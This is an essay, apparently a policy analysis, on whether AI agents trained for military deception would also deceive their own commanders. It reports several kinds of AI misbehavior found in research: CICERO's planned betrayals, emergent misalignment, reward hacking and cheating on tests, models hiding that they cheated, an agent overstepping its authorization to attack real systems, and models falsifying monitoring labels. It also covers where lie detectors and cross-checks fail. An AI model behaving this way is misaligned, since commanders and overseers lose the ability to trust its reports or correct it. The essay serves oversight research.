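An AI cannot lose a career or go to prison, so keeping it honest with its commanders depends almost entirely on training. Developers have had some success training models to be honest. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents acting as researchers had designed further training that reduced ten common failures in a model, including deception. But Anthropic did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is what training an agent to deceive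 an enemy would involve.

An agent can also mislead its commander without writing anything false. Starace and colleagues describe a game character built to deceive. In 95.8% of its deceptions, it misled through true statements and selective framing. A deception agent could similarly report only the enemy movements that suggest success.

Bias in a report can be even harder to detect. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, reports that Claude gave a lower probability of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in its developer, Anthropic. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect. An agent asked whether its own deception is working might give a similarly biased answer, and its commander would have trouble noticing.

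### CICERO and its allies

Meta's CICERO is the best-known attempt to build an honest AI for a game that rewards deceit. *Diplomacy* players negotiate alliances in private and then try to conquer the map. Meta wanted CICERO to be "largely honest and helpful" to the people it played with. Meta trained it on a truthful subset of human games and taught it to send messages that matched its planned moves.

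Park and colleagues' *AI Deception* uses the game records to show that the effort to make CICERO honest had failed. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they could attack. It had planned the betrayal before making the promise, so the broken promise was not the result of a later change of plan. In another game, after a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

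CICERO's design was partly the cause. According to Starace and colleagues, it discarded draft messages that would have revealed a hostile plan, and the remaining drafts sounded cooperative. A player could therefore receive only friendly messages from CICERO when it was about to attack him.

CICERO is from 2022 and misled other players, not the researchers at Meta, so it is weak evidence that an AI deceiver will deceive its own side. It does show that an instruction to be honest can fail when the system is also built to win. A military agent could face the same conflict if its designers reward it for keeping an enemy reserve in place and an honest report would make the commander call off the deception.

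### When one bad habit spreads

Since 2025, researchers have studied a different danger, that training a model in one kind of bad behavior changes how it behaves elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". They further trained language models that already behaved well on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes without disclosing them.

The models then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley's team surveyed experts before publishing, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, notes that the result was highly unexpected.

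One interpretation is that the training pushes the model toward playing a generally malicious character, because a helpful assistant would not quietly sabotage its user. A second group of models supports this reading. They were trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. These models showed no broad misalignment in the original tests.

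The size of the effect is disputed. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* points out that cleaner versions of the experiment on Qwen-2.5 models produced misaligned answers only 4% to 6% of the time. He argues that the higher figures came from hand-picked questions or from questions that asked for answers formatted as code. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the usual scoring method counts some answers that don't show misalignment really spreading beyond the training topic. Both criticisms challenge the size of the effect more than its existence. Even a 4% rate of false reports would be too high for a commander who acts on them, but the rate of bad answers to questions about making quick money can't be read as a rate of false reports.

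Other researchers have found the same pattern with different training. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes work at Imperial College London in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports produced broad misalignment at higher rates than training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) also reports it after reinforcement learning, the method a designer would most likely use to train a deception agent.

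*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) may have the most useful result for anyone who wants an AI to deceive only the enemy. It reports that a model can learn to misbehave in one area and nowhere else, but only if the training includes a penalty that keeps its outputs close to the original model's. Without the penalty, general misbehavior is easier to learn than narrow misbehavior, and more stable. A narrowly deceptive AI may therefore be possible, but designers shouldn't expect to get one by default.

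Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that armies could not solve the problem just by inspecting the training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., October 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., November 2026) found that harmful examples with little effect on their own can have a much larger effect when mixed with ordinary examples. Clarke and colleagues think the contrast teaches the model to connect the bad behavior with the circumstances in which it appeared. A military training set would probably be such a mixture, with a small share of deceptions among honest staff work, so testing the deception examples separately would not be enough.

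### What permission does

In late 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with flaws that let a model score well without solving the problem. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers repeated the training with an added instruction that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, the models still cheated but mostly didn't develop the wider misbehavior. Researchers call this simple and often effective remedy "inoculation prompting".

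Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got the same result with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a model had to cheat to pass. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more likely to misbehave in simulated offices, where they could, for instance, frame a human colleague for a violation. Models that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Giving permission doesn't always help, though. Jose and Stastny cite Golechha and colleagues, who found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

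This looks a lot like military authorization. A soldier who forges an enemy order under an approved plan is obeying his superiors, but one who does so on his own initiative is out of control, even if the forgery is identical. Similarly, a model that cheats with permission is following an instruction, so the training is less likely to turn it into a system that cheats everyone.

Armies require approval mainly so that deceptions don't interfere with each other. These experiments suggest that approval could also be useful in training. Designers could include the terms of a standing approval in every practice deception, so that the agent sees who authorized it, which enemy it may mislead and when the permission ends.

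### Why this doesn't yet make deception training safe

The biggest problem is that permission may confine the bad behavior to certain situations without removing it. When Dubiński and colleagues tested models on questions whose wording or format resembled their training data, much of the misalignment came back. The table compares their results with one from Clarke and colleagues.

| Model and training | Permitted? | Misaligned answers in ordinary tests | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the training |
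|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary conversation | No | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a stated educational purpose | Yes | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, false answers to trivia questions | Yes | None with two differently worded instructions | About 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, 20% cheating mixed with honest answers | Yes | About the same as before training | 15.7% |

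The trivia experiment comes closest to military deception. Researchers instructed the model to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. A commander would want roughly the same behavior, with deception limited to the enemy. Yet under that same instruction, about 12% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When the model was trained on another model's false answers instead of its own, the figure was about 22%.

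A deception agent would write its reports in the same conditions in which the problem returns. It would have the same operation order, unit names and authorization to deceive in front of it whether it was writing a false message or telling the commander how the last one went. A model might pass every honesty test in a peacetime office and still be unreliable at the front.

Dubiński and colleagues also found that misalignment was generally lower when models trained on their own answers, and when the training included their step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's method had both features, so its models may do better than those in the table. The models in the table are also small or old by late 2026 standards.

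A second difficulty is that permission seems to work only when it is part of the training that teaches the deception. Jose and Stastny prepared a model with about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as legitimate. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended this view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had received no preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. An army could not rely on a general lesson about lawful ruses given before the deception training, or judge whether the lesson had worked by asking the model what it believes.

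Military permission also has limits, whereas the experiments mostly permitted cheating outright. An agent would have to recognize where its authority ends, and current models sometimes get this wrong. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which Claude models reached real companies' systems by mistake because the test network was open to the internet. In its written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 identified one company as real but treated being able to reach its system as authorization to attack it. It made this mistake much less often when researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorized. Explicit limits therefore help, but people have to anticipate which ones are needed.

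The victim is also different. In the insecure-code experiment, the model harmed the person it was supposed to serve, whereas a deception agent would mislead an enemy with the full knowledge of the people it serves. Deception learned this way may be less likely to spread to the agent's reports to its own commanders. To test this, researchers could train one group of agents to deceive an opponent with explicit authorization, a second group to do so without it, and a third only on honest tasks. They would then ask each agent for reports in the same military setting and give it a reason to lie, for example by having the commander end the mission if he learns that the enemy is suspicious. Finally, they would compare how often each group conceals the bad news.

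### How often current models cheat

Cheating on a task is easier to measure than lying to a commander, and independent figures for it now exist. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of five models on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. All five cheated at least some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for the answer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. The rates in the table come from *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the tests.

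The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Some of the figures below come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

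| Test | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, July 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two tests used different tasks, so the lower rates in December don't prove that models improved. In Gray Swan's results, cheating rates differ by a factor of almost 80 among models of the same generation, which suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models. The UK institute also thinks that training techniques, and not only a model's abilities, largely determine how much it cheats. An army that wants a model for deception work could therefore reduce its risk a good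 deal by choosing one that rarely cheats.

Even at the best rate, 0.8% per task, the chance that an agent cheats at least once in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. These scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so the rate in routine work may be lower. But Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that small-scale cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings.

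An army could refuse to field a model that cheats too often. This is perhaps the closest equivalent to ending an officer's career, but it works only if tests detect the cheating.

The UK institute warns that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive, and a model may simply take a shortcut that nobody blocked. Models' refusals to admit cheating are more worrying for a commander, because he would depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

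### Can a test catch the lie?

Asking the agent is the easiest test, but it isn't reliable. In the UK tests, neither questioning the models nor reading their written reasoning identified all the cheating. The answer can also depend on who the agent thinks will see it. *Deviant Machines* reports that Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious of the cybersecurity incidents, was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

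Researchers have also tried to detect lies from a model's internal activity. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a game in which a player with a secret role had to confess or lie, and lying was the better way to win. Every model lied at least once. The researchers then examined "features" in some open models, which are patterns of activity that software had labeled with a topic such as "deception and betrayal". Most of these features were rarely active when the models lied, and turning them up or down didn't stop the lying.

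In a second, more successful experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a model prompts that invited insider trading. They found that unlabeled patterns, taken together, separated the cases where the model complied from those where it refused. This tests for rule-breaking rather than lying. The team calls its findings preliminary, and some models in the game played only a few rounds.

Two results listed in the index of Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* are more encouraging. In a 2024 study, a simple test of models' internal activity detected when they were about to act on hidden bad behavior. A 2026 method trains models to report behaviors they learned in earlier training. In both cases the researchers had planted the behavior themselves, so they knew what to look for.

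Military deception would add a difficulty that these tests don't have, because a detector that responds to deception in general would go off constantly in an agent whose job is to deceive. A useful detector would have to distinguish among a false message to the enemy, a false report to the commander, and a truthful report about a false message.

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 reports are false, a detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest reports will flag 9 false reports and about 50 honest ones. Only about 15% of its alarms would be real, and a tired staff might start to ignore them.

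### Restricting the training

One way to lower the risk is to limit who trains AI systems to deceive, and how. Starace and colleagues propose four levels for research on deceptive AI, modeled on the biosafety levels that govern work with dangerous germs. Reviewers score a project from 1 to 4 on five questions:

- how many basic ethical principles its misuse would violate
- how severe the harm could be
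- whether anyone could undo it
- how many people it could affect
- whether those people are especially vulnerable

The highest single score sets the level, regardless of the researchers' intentions. Level 1 requires ethics approval and documentation, and level 2 adds controls on access to the code. At level 3, anyone who builds a deceptive capability must also develop ways to detect and counter it. Level 4 restricts the full method to named, vetted people and adds outside security audits and government notification. Starace and colleagues place CICERO at level 2 and the insecure-code experiment at level 3.

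The most valuable part of the scheme for an army is the requirement to build the detector alongside the deceiver, because an army otherwise has a strong incentive to fund only the deceiver. But the scheme fits military work poorly. Level 4 covers anything designed to evade detection, which includes almost every military deception, so a program that schedules decoys might be classed with one that forges a president's voice. Notifying the government also achieves little when the government runs the project. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that adoption would be voluntary and that they tested the scheme on only eight cases, which they scored themselves.

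Restricting training in deception would not remove it either, since systems like CICERO learned to deceive by trying to win. An army that never trained an agent to deceive would still have to check whether it does.

### One model to deceive, another to report

An army could also divide the work between two models. One would choose and send the false signals. The other, which had never been trained on deception, would read the first model's log and the intelligence reports, and report to the commander on what was happening. The reporting model would not be rewarded for a successful deception, so it would have less reason to hide a failure. It would also write its reports under instructions that don't authorize lying.

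A variant would keep a single model but isolate part of its knowledge. Anthropic's index describes a method of confining sensitive knowledge to modules that developers can switch on or off. In principle, a commander could switch off the deception module before asking for a report. However, the method controls a model's knowledge, and a model can leave out bad news without special knowledge of deception.

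The main objection to separation is that the honest model can be no more accurate than its sources. If the deceiving model leaves an event out of its log, the honest model's report will omit it too. The commander may then trust the report more than he should because it comes from the honest model.

The reporter may not be honest either. In simulations from summer 2026, Anthropic found that leading models from several companies falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI systems. The researchers were looking for failures, so the results don't show how common such failures are. Another study in Anthropic's index found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so adding a model doesn't necessarily add a check.

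The two models would also have to stay separate during training. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier work in which one model passed a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, provided that both started from the same base model. If engineers trained the reporter on the deceiver's output to help it understand the logs, they might undo the separation. Using models from different developers would reduce that risk but would require a second supplier and a second set of tests.

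### Checking the report against the world

The 2025 survey *AI Deception* calls for independent audits and verifiable reporting. For a deception agent, this could mean comparing its log with evidence it does not control. Each transmitter would record what it sent, friendly receivers would note the false signals they pick up, and an officer would compare these records with the agent's account. Someone also has to search all the right records. When Anthropic looked for incidents like those in the cybersecurity tests, its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set that later turned out to contain a fourth incident.

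Such a check is good at catching an agent that repeatedly leaves signals out of its log. If friendly sensors can observe 60% of what the agent sends, a single unlogged signal has a 60% chance of discovery. With five unlogged signals, the chance of finding at least one is about 99%, as long as the omissions don't depend on where the sensors are.

Checking the AI agent's reports against sensor data is much less useful for the question a commander cares about most, whether the enemy believes the story, because no sensor records belief. Intelligence officers can form their own estimate from intercepted messages and troop movements, and they should do so before seeing the agent's estimate so that it doesn't influence theirs. If the two estimates differ, either could be wrong, but the commander at least knows to ask why.

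The agent is also unusually well placed to mislead the sensors that are supposed to check it, because it was built to make several sensors agree on something false. Sealed records inside the transmitters are safer evidence than a friendly radar picture because the agent has no legitimate need to influence them. An army could also put an officer outside the deception staff in control of the records, though one more person would then know about the deception.
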